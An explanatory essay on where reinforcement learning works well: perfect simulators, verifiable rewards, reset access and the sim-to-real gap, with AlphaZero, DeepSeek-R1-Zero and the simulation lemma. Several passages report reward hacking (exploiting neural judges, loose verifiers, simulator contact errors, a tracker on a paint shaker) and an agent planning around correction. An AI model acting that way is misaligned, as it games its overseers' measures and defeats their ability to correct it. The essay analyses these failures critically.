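# Perfect simulators and the sim-to-real gap: where AI can learn by trial and error

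## Learning by trial and error, and why simulators matter

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score for how well the action turned out, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. For some tasks, it can practise in a simulator, which is another program that computes what would follow from each action. A chess program can play itself millions of times a day because a computer can work out the result of any move exactly and with very little computation. But when a program proposes a new drug, somebody has to make the compound and test it on living cells, which may take days or weeks.

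Most machine learning starts from examples instead. The program receives an input and the right output, such as a photograph and the label "cat", and adjusts itself until its own output matches. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin this way by predicting the next word in an enormous body of human writing, where the text supplies the correct answer. Trial and error yields less information per attempt, because the learner finds out only how good its own choice was, not how good the alternatives were. But it does not depend on a stock of examples. A program that only imitates grandmasters will struggle to get far beyond them, whereas one that learns from wins and losses can keep improving even when it is already better than any human player.

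### One cycle in a small game

Two players start with four counters and take turns removing one or two of them. Whoever takes the last counter wins. In RL, the environment is whatever the learner acts on and gets observations and rewards from, which here is the game, including the opponent. The observation is the number of counters left. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing the next action. In large problems the policy is usually a neural network, but a small table of probabilities is enough for this game. Before training, the table gives equal probabilities to taking one counter and taking two.

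Suppose the learner takes one. The opponent, who also plays at random, takes two of the remaining three, and the learner wins by taking the last. That is one episode, a complete attempt from start to reward. The reward is +1 (a loss would have brought −1). Before the next episode, the learning algorithm updates the learner by making its moves from the won game a little more likely, so the chance of taking one from four counters might rise from 50 to 52 per cent.

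One win is weak evidence that a move is good, because bad moves sometimes win too. With random play on both sides, opening with one counter wins 75 per cent of games and opening with two wins 50 per cent. By the usual statistical formulas, telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence takes around 55 games with each opening. A computer plays 110 such games in well under a second. If each game were a laboratory experiment lasting a day, learning the same thing about a single decision in a trivial game would take more than three months. RL needs a great many trials, so its practicality depends heavily on how long each one takes.

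### AlphaZero

The model case is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and almost nothing else. It had no human games, opening books or advice about how much each piece is worth. The rules determine which moves are legal, what position follows from each, when the game is over and who has won. Because these rules define the game, a program that applies them is a perfect simulator, meaning one whose outcomes exactly match those of the domain it simulates.

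*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, which is too many to list in advance. AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the final result, v, on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). Before each move of a training game, Monte Carlo tree search runs 800 short simulations from the current position, using the rules to get from one position to the next. The search favours moves that the network rates highly and that have seldom been tried. The share of simulations that goes to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which tends to be better than p because the search looks ahead. The program uses π to pick a move, then does the same for the other side, and repeats this until the rules determine a result,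 z.

Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual outcome. The second pulls the network's quick move estimates towards those produced by the search, and the last keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network improves the search, and the games played using that search then train a better network. Play is random at first, but because the same network plays both sides, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

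| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 140 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Games per second | about 1,360 | about 560 | about 125 |
| Overtook an earlier champion program after | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) |
| Final match | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses against Stockfish | won 91.2% against Elmo | won 61% against AlphaGo Zero |

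The times and match results come from the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Older accounts often give 34 hours and 21 million games for Go, which are the figures from the 2017 preprint. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, pointed out that the run in the final version is much longer.

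A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games, so the nine hours reflect a large computing budget as well as a perfect simulator. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, but the rules alone were enough to make the game it practised identical to the one it played in the match. It therefore still beat Stockfish from every common human opening that the team tried. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the final results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote that the method might master any game in which both players can see everything, but that AI systems with one highly developed skill often fail when the task changes slightly.

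### From board games to language models

Conversation has no rulebook that declares a winner. For some years developers who wanted to apply RL to language models therefore asked people to compare answers, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and used its predictions as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced this reward model with a function that simply checks the answer, and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Such a checking function is a verifier: it judges whether a finished answer is right, without necessarily simulating how anyone reached it. Training maximises the average of

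v(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where v is the verifier's score for answer y to question x. The KL term measures how far the model's distribution over answers has drifted from that of a fixed reference model, and β sets the price of drifting.

The model writes several answers to the same question, a program checks each one, and an update to the model makes the answers that passed more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used form of this update called group relative policy optimisation. The older standard method needs an extra network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate the expected reward. The group-relative method instead uses the average reward of the group of answers. This saves memory, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, but usually requires many more answers per question.

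Say the model writes eight answers and three are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

- mean = 3/8 = 0.375
- standard deviation = √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484
- advantage of a correct answer = (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- advantage of a wrong answer = (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update raises the probability of every token in the three correct answers, whether or not it helped, and lowers the probability of every token in the other five. A limit called clipping keeps the update small. If the limit is 0.2, the training objective stops rewarding further increases once a token in a correct answer is 1.2 times as likely as before, and further decreases once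 a token in a wrong answer is 0.8 times as likely.

If a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct answer's advantage is √((1 − p)/p). A single success in eight therefore gets +2.65, about twice as much as each of the three above. When all eight answers fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, however accurate the verifier. When all eight fail, partial credit is one way around this. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also used groups of eight, for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and gave some reward to programs that compiled but failed the proof check. The reward rose quickly, but the paper warns that this does not by itself establish that the model had become better at writing verified programs. The reward can also rise when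 more programs compile without passing the proof check.

The best-documented early large-scale success is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that had learned from text and trained it further without worked solutions. A rule compared its final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and a compiler ran its code against prepared tests. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which came to about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

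Guo and colleagues also reported where the method stopped working. They avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because the model learned to exploit them. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. They had no reliable check for writing, so they used human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of RL. Checks do exist in software engineering, but they did little RL there because each evaluation took too long. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) have since worked out conditions under which a verifier that accepts some wrong answers makes reward rise while correctness falls. They find that the feedback available during training is in general not enough to detect this, and that detecting it takes separate audits of whether the answers are right.

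### The "era of experience"

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, base a general forecast for AI on this history. They describe three eras. In the era of simulation, RL mastered board games, video games and other tasks that had a simulator and a clear reward. The era of human data brought language models, which are far more general but learn mainly by imitation. In the coming era of experience, they expect AI agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of short exchanges. A chart in the essay, reproduced in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, shows the field's interest in RL peaking around AlphaZero, falling, and recovering with AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematical proofs.

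Silver and Sutton's argument depends on where the reward comes from. When an expert rates a proposed cake recipe, the reward reflects what the expert expects, so an agent can never discover a better recipe than the expert can recognise. If people instead eat the cake and report how it tasted, the reward measures a consequence of the recipe. Silver and Sutton call such rewards grounded, meaning "signals that arise from the environment itself". Exam results could ground the reward for a tutoring system, and measured carbon dioxide levels could do so for a system working on climate change. To keep such agents useful to particular people, Silver and Sutton sketch a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit a user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's reported satisfaction would correct it over time.

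Critics have challenged that sketch. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) accepts the forecast but asks which observations should become rewards, and which should take priority when two conflict. Silver and Sutton's essay answers neither question. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* uses the fitness example to show that if the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, an agent can score very well by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. It argues that user feedback may not fix this, since a capable enough agent could plan around attempts to correct it. Silver and Sutton present their scheme as one possible approach and concede that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, but the objection stands because someone must still choose what to measure, and training will optimize whatever is measured. Chess doesn't have this problem because the rules of the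 game also define winning.

Silver and Sutton also acknowledge in the essay that agents in the era of simulation never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. When an agent has to learn from physical experience, it can learn no faster than events happen. Trials of a new drug, for example, can't be finished overnight. Silver and Sutton suggest that this may naturally slow AI that improves itself.

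### The sim-to-real gap

Engineers can try to avoid that delay by simulating the physical system too, but then the simulator is only an approximation. The sim-to-real gap is J_sim(π) − J_real(π), where J_sim(π) is the average reward that a policy π earns in the simulator and J_real(π) is the average reward it earns in the real system. For AlphaZero the gap was zero by definition. For a robot that learned to walk in a simulation with slightly wrong friction, the gap may be large enough that the robot falls over in the real world. Nobody has a simulator of a living cell accurate enough to make the comparison worthwhile, so the learner has to experiment on the cell itself and wait for it to respond.

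AlphaZero fits the idea that AI will advance quickly where a perfect simulator exists and slowly everywhere else. DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits it less neatly. On its mathematics problems it had only an answer key, not a simulator in any rich sense, and it began with a great deal of knowledge from human text that AlphaZero never had. A reliable check, attempts that take little time or compute, and a good starting point may each explain some of the progress that this idea credits to the simulator. How far does access to an accurate simulator determine what AI can learn quickly?

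## What makes an environment good to learn in

A simulator is accurate to the extent that actions have the same consequences in it as in the domain it simulates. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the domain moves to state s′ when the learner takes action a in state s, and let Q(s′ | s, a) be the same probability in the simulator. The simulator's outcomes are exact if Q = P for every state the learner can reach and every action it can take there. In chess, all these probabilities are 0 or 1. Backgammon has dice, so a backgammon program is exact if it rolls each number with the right probability, even though nobody can predict a particular game.

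A perfect simulator meets this condition because it applies the rules that define the domain. Philosophers call such rules constitutive. Checkmate would not exist without the rules of chess, whereas people would still drive without traffic laws. The games that a correct chess program plays against itself are therefore real games of chess, and programmers can find an error in it, such as a mishandled castling move, by checking it against the rulebook. A weather model represents an atmosphere that exists independently of the model. Even if its programmers write the equations of motion correctly, it can predict rain on the wrong day because the starting measurements were sparse or the grid was too coarse, and they can only discover the error by comparing the forecast with the actual weather.

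The same simulator can be perfect for one purpose and approximate for another. Researchers compare learning algorithms on tasks inside MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and it is perfect for this because the tasks exist only in the simulator. If an engineer trains a policy in MuJoCo and then runs it on a real robot arm, MuJoCo is only an approximation of the arm's physics.

AlphaZero used the rules of its games both to play training games and to look ahead during search. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, dropped the assumption of a perfect simulator by learning its own model to search with. DeepMind's paper on MuZero, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), reports that it matched the best planning programs at chess and Go, and that in Go the learned model still worked well in searches up to a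 hundred times longer than those it had trained on. But MuZero still played its training games under the true rules and learned from the true results, so it needed a simulator that could easily produce a vast number of exact games.

### Six properties that can fail separately

People who call chess a perfect environment usually mean that it has several convenient properties, including exact outcomes. An environment can lack any one of the six below and still have the others.

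| Property | A case where it alone is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact outcomes | A fast robot simulator with the wrong friction |
| Exact reward | A program that runs just as it would for a customer, scored by tests that miss a bug |
| Low cost | A computation that finishes in a minute because 10,000 rented processors share it |
| Speed | A week-long calculation on one cheap chip, where every step needs the result of the last |
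| Parallel copies | Software whose licence covers a single machine |
| Reset to an earlier state | A game on a public chess server, where nobody can take back twenty moves |

A fast computation can still be expensive. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, the one-minute computation in the table costs about $333, and a million of them cost $333 million. Speed can also be the bottleneck in an environment that is otherwise good. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the checks were exact, but the graphics processors that ran the language model sat nearly idle while ordinary processors checked each step of each proof. Buying more graphics processors would not have helped. *RLVP* recommends running many checkers beside each graphics processor.

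Environments differ in which states a learner can reset to. In standard RL, the learner submits a policy and gets back one run, which always begins from an initial state. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes stronger kinds of access. With a "local simulator", the learner can also restart from any state it has already visited. With an exploratory reset distribution, it can start from states chosen in advance to cover the problem well. "Hybrid resets" allow both.

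Resets, which return a learner to a saved point, help most when the way back is long and unreliable. For example, a corridor might have ten doors with four handles each. One handle opens the door, any other ends the episode, and the only reward lies behind the last door. Guessing the whole sequence takes about a million episodes on average (4¹⁰). A learner that can save its place after each door needs about four pulls per door, or 40 in all. Without resets, it could write down the handles that worked and repeat them from the start, which still takes only about 220 pulls. But if the right handle jams one time in ten and ends the episode, only 39 per cent of attempts get back to the tenth door.

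Theory only partly supports the benefits of resets. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier work had proved them for problems that linear formulas can describe, but that almost nothing was known about large problems that need neural networks.

### The Go-Explore dispute

In 2018 Uber's AI laboratory announced that an algorithm called Go-Explore had solved *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player crosses room after room of traps and seldom scores. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes the algorithm more fully. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, treating similar ones as the same. It picks one, restores the game emulator to that exact moment, takes up to 100 random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. Afterwards it trains a neural network to reproduce the best runs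 in a version of the game with added randomness. When the archive recorded the player's room, position, level and keys, the trained networks averaged 1,731,645 points, compared with the human record of 1.2 million.

Many researchers thought that resetting the emulator to an earlier moment was cheating, because the real world can't be reset and competing algorithms had played from the beginning each time. Ecoffet and colleagues then built a version that learns to return to a chosen situation by playing. With similar information about the game, it averaged 97,728 points, about an eighteenth of the score with resets but far above the previous best of 11,618 for algorithms without that information. The difference between the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of resets, because they also explored and trained differently, and the second was still improving when its run ended. Ecoffet and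 colleagues also tested Go-Explore with resets on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. Its final policies succeeded in 99 per cent of trials, while a standard RL algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames. All of these results came from simulation, and the researchers concede that some lucky sequences may never be repeatable in a world with chance in it.

Nan Jiang's *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) offers a way to settle the argument. Jiang, an RL researcher, had suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks. A collaborator replied that modelling how the beams reflect would be a large research project in itself. The collaborator meant what Jiang calls a "digital twin", a near-replica of the real system for training the policy that will eventually run there. Jiang meant a "vibe simulator", a crude imitation for testing whether the plan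 works at all, including how to collect data, which algorithm to run on them, and how to evaluate the result. Researchers then discard the policy trained in the vibe simulator and repeat the procedure on the real system.

In a digital twin, the engineer should use everything the computer allows, including resets, because only the final policy has to work in the real world. In a vibe simulator, resets defeat the purpose, because practice there must obey the same restrictions as learning in the real world. By Jiang's reasoning, Go-Explore is a fair method for anyone who wants a strong game player or has an accurate simulator of a robot, but not for learning directly on a machine that nobody can rewind. That seems right, and it means that a high score in a simulator is hard to interpret until the simulator's makers say which use they intend.

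Resetting a computer also takes more than reloading a file. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), an exploration method that still depends on resets, has to save the positions and velocities in the physics engine, the random seed that fixes where the targets are, and the recent images the learner has seen. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), the sandboxes where AI agents write code commonly restore the edited files without resetting the running programs, so memory and disk no longer match. Saving a whole virtual machine avoids this, but each save takes 0.2 to 2 seconds and each restore takes up to 0.7 seconds. Those delays add up when an agent tries thousands of branches.

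### Checking an answer

A verifier was enough for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics problems because nothing outside the model had to respond while it worked. An agent that repairs a server has to see what each command did before choosing the next, so it needs an environment that responds to each command, which a verifier that only checks the final result can't do.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes verification the centre of a general claim. His "verifier's law" holds that AI is easier to train on a task the more verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five conditions:

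1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

The list does not include exact simulation or resets. The second and third conditions concern the pace of learning, and the other three concern the reward. The fifth deserves more weight than it usually gets. Guessing a random password of twelve letters and digits meets the first four, but a wrong guess gives no hint about how to make a better one, and trying every possibility at a million a second would take about 100 million years. Wei points out that most benchmarks also mark each answer right or wrong, but that averaging over many questions gives a graded score. This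 works when the questions resemble one another and the learner already gets some right.

His evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also observes that benchmarks without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That weakens his case, because tasks that are hard to check rarely become benchmarks, so solved benchmarks are little evidence of how AI would do on such tasks. The law is better read as a well-motivated conjecture than as a measured relationship.

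Checking is not always easier than solving. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve and only a moment to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, in Wei's example, takes about as long as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, while finding out whether it is good for people would take years. How hard something is to check also depends partly on whether anyone has thought of a good method. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested language models as judges of other models' answers, lists multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) among the tasks with no great shortcut for checking, but mathematicians have found one. To check whether AB = C, one can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones, which for tables of 1,000 by 1,000 takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. A wrong C passes this check at most half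 the time, so it passes ten independent checks less than one time in a thousand.

John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a case where checking is harder than generating. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth argues that people think of checking as the easy part because their examples come from problems selected for being easy to check. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected in the replies that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. The checker can reject an obscure one and ask for one that obviously stops. Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary, who will look for a program that only seems certain to stop. Christiano replied that such a trick is usually easy to confirm once someone points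 it out.

In RL, training pushes a policy towards whatever the verifier accepts, so a policy trained against a loose verifier acts something like an adversary, though it has no intentions. A proof assistant is a strict verifier that rejects any theorem submitted without a complete formal proof, even if the theorem is true. The learner loses some correct answers this way, but it can rely on the verdict.

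Preparation can also make answers easy to check. Marking a competition problem takes no effort with an answer key, but *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that without one, checking a bare final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. "Verifiable" therefore covers two kinds of problem. Some can be checked as they stand, like a Sudoku. Others can be checked because somebody has already solved them, and developers train AI on these hoping the skill will carry over to problems nobody has solved. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics training used the second kind, so its verifier can check only problems that have an answer key.

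A recent result in algebra belongs to the first. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, held that one can always undo a map built from polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space near each point, is a constant other than zero. In July 2026 work with the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the whole check. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and three different points land on the same spot, so nothing can undo the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it in the proof assistant Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Finding the map was harder. By Tao's count, a general map of that degree would have to satisfy 1,299 equations with only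 120 adjustable numbers per polynomial, which makes a brute-force search look hopeless. A counterexample would have been just as easy to check in 1939, so an easy check makes a problem suitable for trial and error but doesn't determine how long the search will take.

### What trials cost

Suppose a learner needs a million trials. If each trial is a one-second check and 1,000 machines share the work, they finish in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If each trial is instead a two-day test on living cells, and 384 run at a time (the number of wells on a common type of laboratory plate), the work takes 2,605 batches, or about 14 years.

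The laboratory is about 450,000 times slower, almost entirely because each plate takes two days. A richer laboratory could run every plate at once and finish in two days, but then the learner would have to choose all million experiments before seeing a single result. Trial and error needs rounds, so that the learner can use earlier results to choose later experiments. Each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps built on the one before. If every step had to wait two days for its rewards, the training would take 57 years. Running more plates at once would add trials to each step but wouldn't shorten the wait.

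Noise multiplies the bill. A proof checker gives the same verdict on the same proof every time, so one check is enough. Two dishes of cells that get the same compound will give somewhat different readings. Suppose the true averages of two candidate compounds differ by half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation describes the scatter of single readings. The number of readings needed for each compound is roughly

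n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.5 this comes to about 63 readings each, or 126 for one comparison. Halving the difference quadruples the number. Testing all million candidates 63 times would stretch the 14 years to about 900.

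In practice, a laboratory would drop most candidates after one poor result, and methods for choosing the most informative experiment next can save far more experiments. Repeating a measurement also reduces only random error. If the incubator runs warm, every reading is off in the same direction, and averaging 63 of them doesn't remove that error.

A simulator that involves chance can repeat the same random events for two policies, so comparing them can take fewer trials. For example, two backgammon policies can play with the same dice rolls. If the shared rolls make their results correlate at 0.9, about seven pairs of games compare the policies as precisely as 63 games for each policy with independent rolls. A biologist can divide one batch of cells between two compounds, which removes some of the variation, but can't give both dishes the same random events.

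### Five environments

| | Can a program give exact outcomes? | Reward | Time per trial | Copies at once | Return to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Exact | Under a minute | Thousands | Yes |
| Proof assistant | Yes | Exact for the statement as written | Often seconds | Thousands | Yes |
| Web service | For the software, not its users | Depends on the goal | Seconds to weeks | Many test copies, one live service | Test copies only |
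| Fusion reactor | No | Measured, with error | One pulse plus preparation | Usually one | No |
| Mouse | No | Measured, with much variation | Often weeks or months | As many as the laboratory can house | No |

Even in Go, a simulator is perfect only for the set of rules it implements, and players use several sets that can score the same final position differently. A proof assistant is both a simulator and a verifier. After each step it computes exactly what remains to be proved, and at the end it accepts or rejects the whole proof. It can't check whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.

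Only part of the web service can be copied exactly. Its code is a set of formal rules, so a copy of the code and database behaves just like the original, but the copy doesn't include the customers or the outside companies whose systems the service calls. Actions on the live service can also have lasting effects. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during the training of AI agents, does not simply replay an agent's actions, because repeating some of them, such as a payment, has further lasting effects. It keeps agents away from outside systems altogether. *Planarian* (2026) goes further and lets an agent save and roll back the state of remote services, including those that offer no such function, while the agent keeps its memory of what failed. But a rollback cannot undo effects on people, such as a customer having read an email.

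Operators of a fusion reactor can start a new pulse but can't undo a bad one, which may damage the machine. Physics World reported a panel discussion of a similar problem in particle physics, where one mistake could send protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist on the panel, said that RL can be expected to work well where experiments are very quick and essentially free, as with AlphaGo, but that even harmless experiments on a physical system take time and money.

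The mouse is the worst of these environments by nearly every measure. Drug researchers also usually study mice as stand-ins for patients, so a treatment that works perfectly in mice may still fail in people, much as a skill learned in a simulator may fail on a real robot.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose somebody builds a program that follows every atom in a living cell and always gets the outcome right, but needs a year of computing for each second of the cell's life. Researchers could reset it and look at any molecule at any moment, but a two-day experiment would take 172,800 years, so the real cell is better for trial and error. The program might still be worth running to study one brief event that no microscope can follow, but that is a different use from training a policy. Researchers would also have to check its accuracy against real cells, experiment by experiment, whereas a chess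 program needs no comparison with the world. Few simulators of physical things will be exact, so it matters how small errors add up over many steps. A result called the simulation lemma puts a bound on this accumulated error.

If AlphaZero's perfect chess simulator gave a player one point for each piece it captured and nothing for checkmate, the program would learn to play this game very well. Outcomes would still be exact, and games would take no more time or compute. But the program would take a rook and allow mate on the next move if that yielded more captures. More training would make it worse at chess, because it would get better at capturing pieces instead of winning. This problem wouldn't show up in the sim-to-real gap, which would be zero because the same mistaken reward would apply in both settings and the program would score as highly in real games as in the simulator.

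## How errors in a simulator carry over to the real world

Suppose a simulated robot never slips, while the real one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping and falling at each step. The simulator is nearly right about any single step, but over 1,000 steps the real robot has a 63 per cent chance of falling at least once, while the simulated one never falls.

### The simulation lemma

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment the reality gap, and distinguish it from the sim-to-real gap in performance that it causes. The simulation lemma bounds the gap in performance using three quantities:

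- e_R is the largest difference between the simulated and the real reward for any state and action.
- e_P is the largest total variation distance between the simulator's probabilities Q and the real probabilities P, over all states and actions. This distance is the biggest disagreement about the probability of any event. If a gripper drops a cup 5 per cent of the time in reality and 2 per cent in the simulator, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.03.
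- γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

The value V(s) of a policy is the average discounted total of the rewards that it earns from state s onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no value exceeds R_max/(1 − γ). For any policy and any starting state, the lemma then gives

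|V_sim(s) − V_real(s)| ≤ e_R/(1 − γ) + γ e_P R_max/(1 − γ)²

To derive it, let Δ be the largest difference between the two values in any state, and look one step ahead. The immediate rewards differ by at most e_R. The next states differ too, because up to e_P of the probability goes to the wrong places. In the worst case it moves from the best possible state to the worst, which costs e_P R_max/(1 − γ), or γ times that after discounting. From the next state onwards the two values again differ by at most Δ, which discounting reduces to γΔ. Therefore

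Δ ≤ e_R + γ e_P R_max/(1 − γ) + γΔ

Moving γΔ to the left side and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma. The last term is squared because an error can occur at any of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each error can affect every later step.

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version, which compares transition probabilities one by one. They wanted to know how often an algorithm must visit a state before its own estimates for that state are good enough to plan with. Later papers, such as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), use the form above but divide by two because they measure the transition error on a scale twice as large.

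With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and exact rewards, a policy's value lies between 0 and 100. The second column below gives the lemma's bound, and the third gives a tighter one from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

| Transition error e_P | Classic bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

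At an error of 0.01, the classic bound is too loose to be useful, since it allows a policy worth 100 in the simulator to be worth 1 in reality. At 0.1, the bound exceeds the largest possible difference. Lobel and Parr attribute this to double counting. The usual proof adds another e_P of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They instead track the share of probability on which the two environments still agree, which is at least (1 − e_P)ᵗ after t steps. When the rewards are exact and R_max = 1, their bound is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e_P)).

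No general bound can be lower, because one simple case reaches it. A machine in the simulator earns 1 at every step for ever, while the real machine breaks down for good with probability e_P at each step. In most systems the loss is smaller, because many errors are harmless, some cancel, and the system can often recover from a mistake. The lemma also applies the largest error anywhere to every state, including states that the policy never reaches. For example, a robot that stays on the pavement is unaffected if the simulator models ice wrongly. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version that uses the average error over the states the policy visits in the simulator.

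### Why training makes the errors worse

All these bounds hold for a policy fixed in advance. But training selects the policy that scores best in the simulator, and a policy can score well because it is good or because the simulator's errors favour it. Suppose 1,000 policies are all worth 50 in reality, and the simulator's scores for them are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The top score will be about 66, although the policy that earned it is worth only 50.

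Reinforcement learning does this more thoroughly than a lottery among 1,000 candidates, because each update moves the policy further towards whatever raised the score. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation just by exploiting the model's inaccuracies. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an investor's essay on robotics, gives an example from MuJoCo, which lets solid objects sink slightly into one another to make contact easier to compute. A person watching a simulated hand hold a jar would hardly notice, but over millions of attempts a learner can grow to depend on a grip that no real hand could have. This is a form of reward hacking, like passing an incomplete set of software tests without fixing the program. It also makes the averaged version of the lemma less reassuring, since training can steer the policy into the states where the simulator is most wrong.

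Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best policy in the real world by up to twice the value error. If the error is at most 9 points, a policy worth 80 in the real world and one worth 62 could both score 71 in the simulator. Training could end with either, so it could lose 18 points.

In that example, engineers will discover if the chosen policy's score was too high when they run it on the robot. But they can miss that a better policy's score was too low, however many days the robot works well, because they never run the better policy.

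### Chaos and contact

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until the outcomes no longer resemble each other. The blog essay *Reinforcement learning, deterministic chaos, and scaling simulation* gives the example of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. Two double pendulums that start almost identically diverge within 30 seconds. If an error doubles every second, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to a metre in 20 seconds. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely delays this by only 10 seconds.

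But chaos limits long predictions more than learning. A policy that reads its sensors 20 or 200 times a second does not need an accurate prediction of where everything will be in half a minute. The lemma also compares averages over many possible futures, so a simulator may get every individual tumble wrong and still give the right chance of falling. Feedback helps only if the policy can recover from its current situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, points out that acting in a closed loop amplifies any mismatch, because each action changes what the robot will face next.

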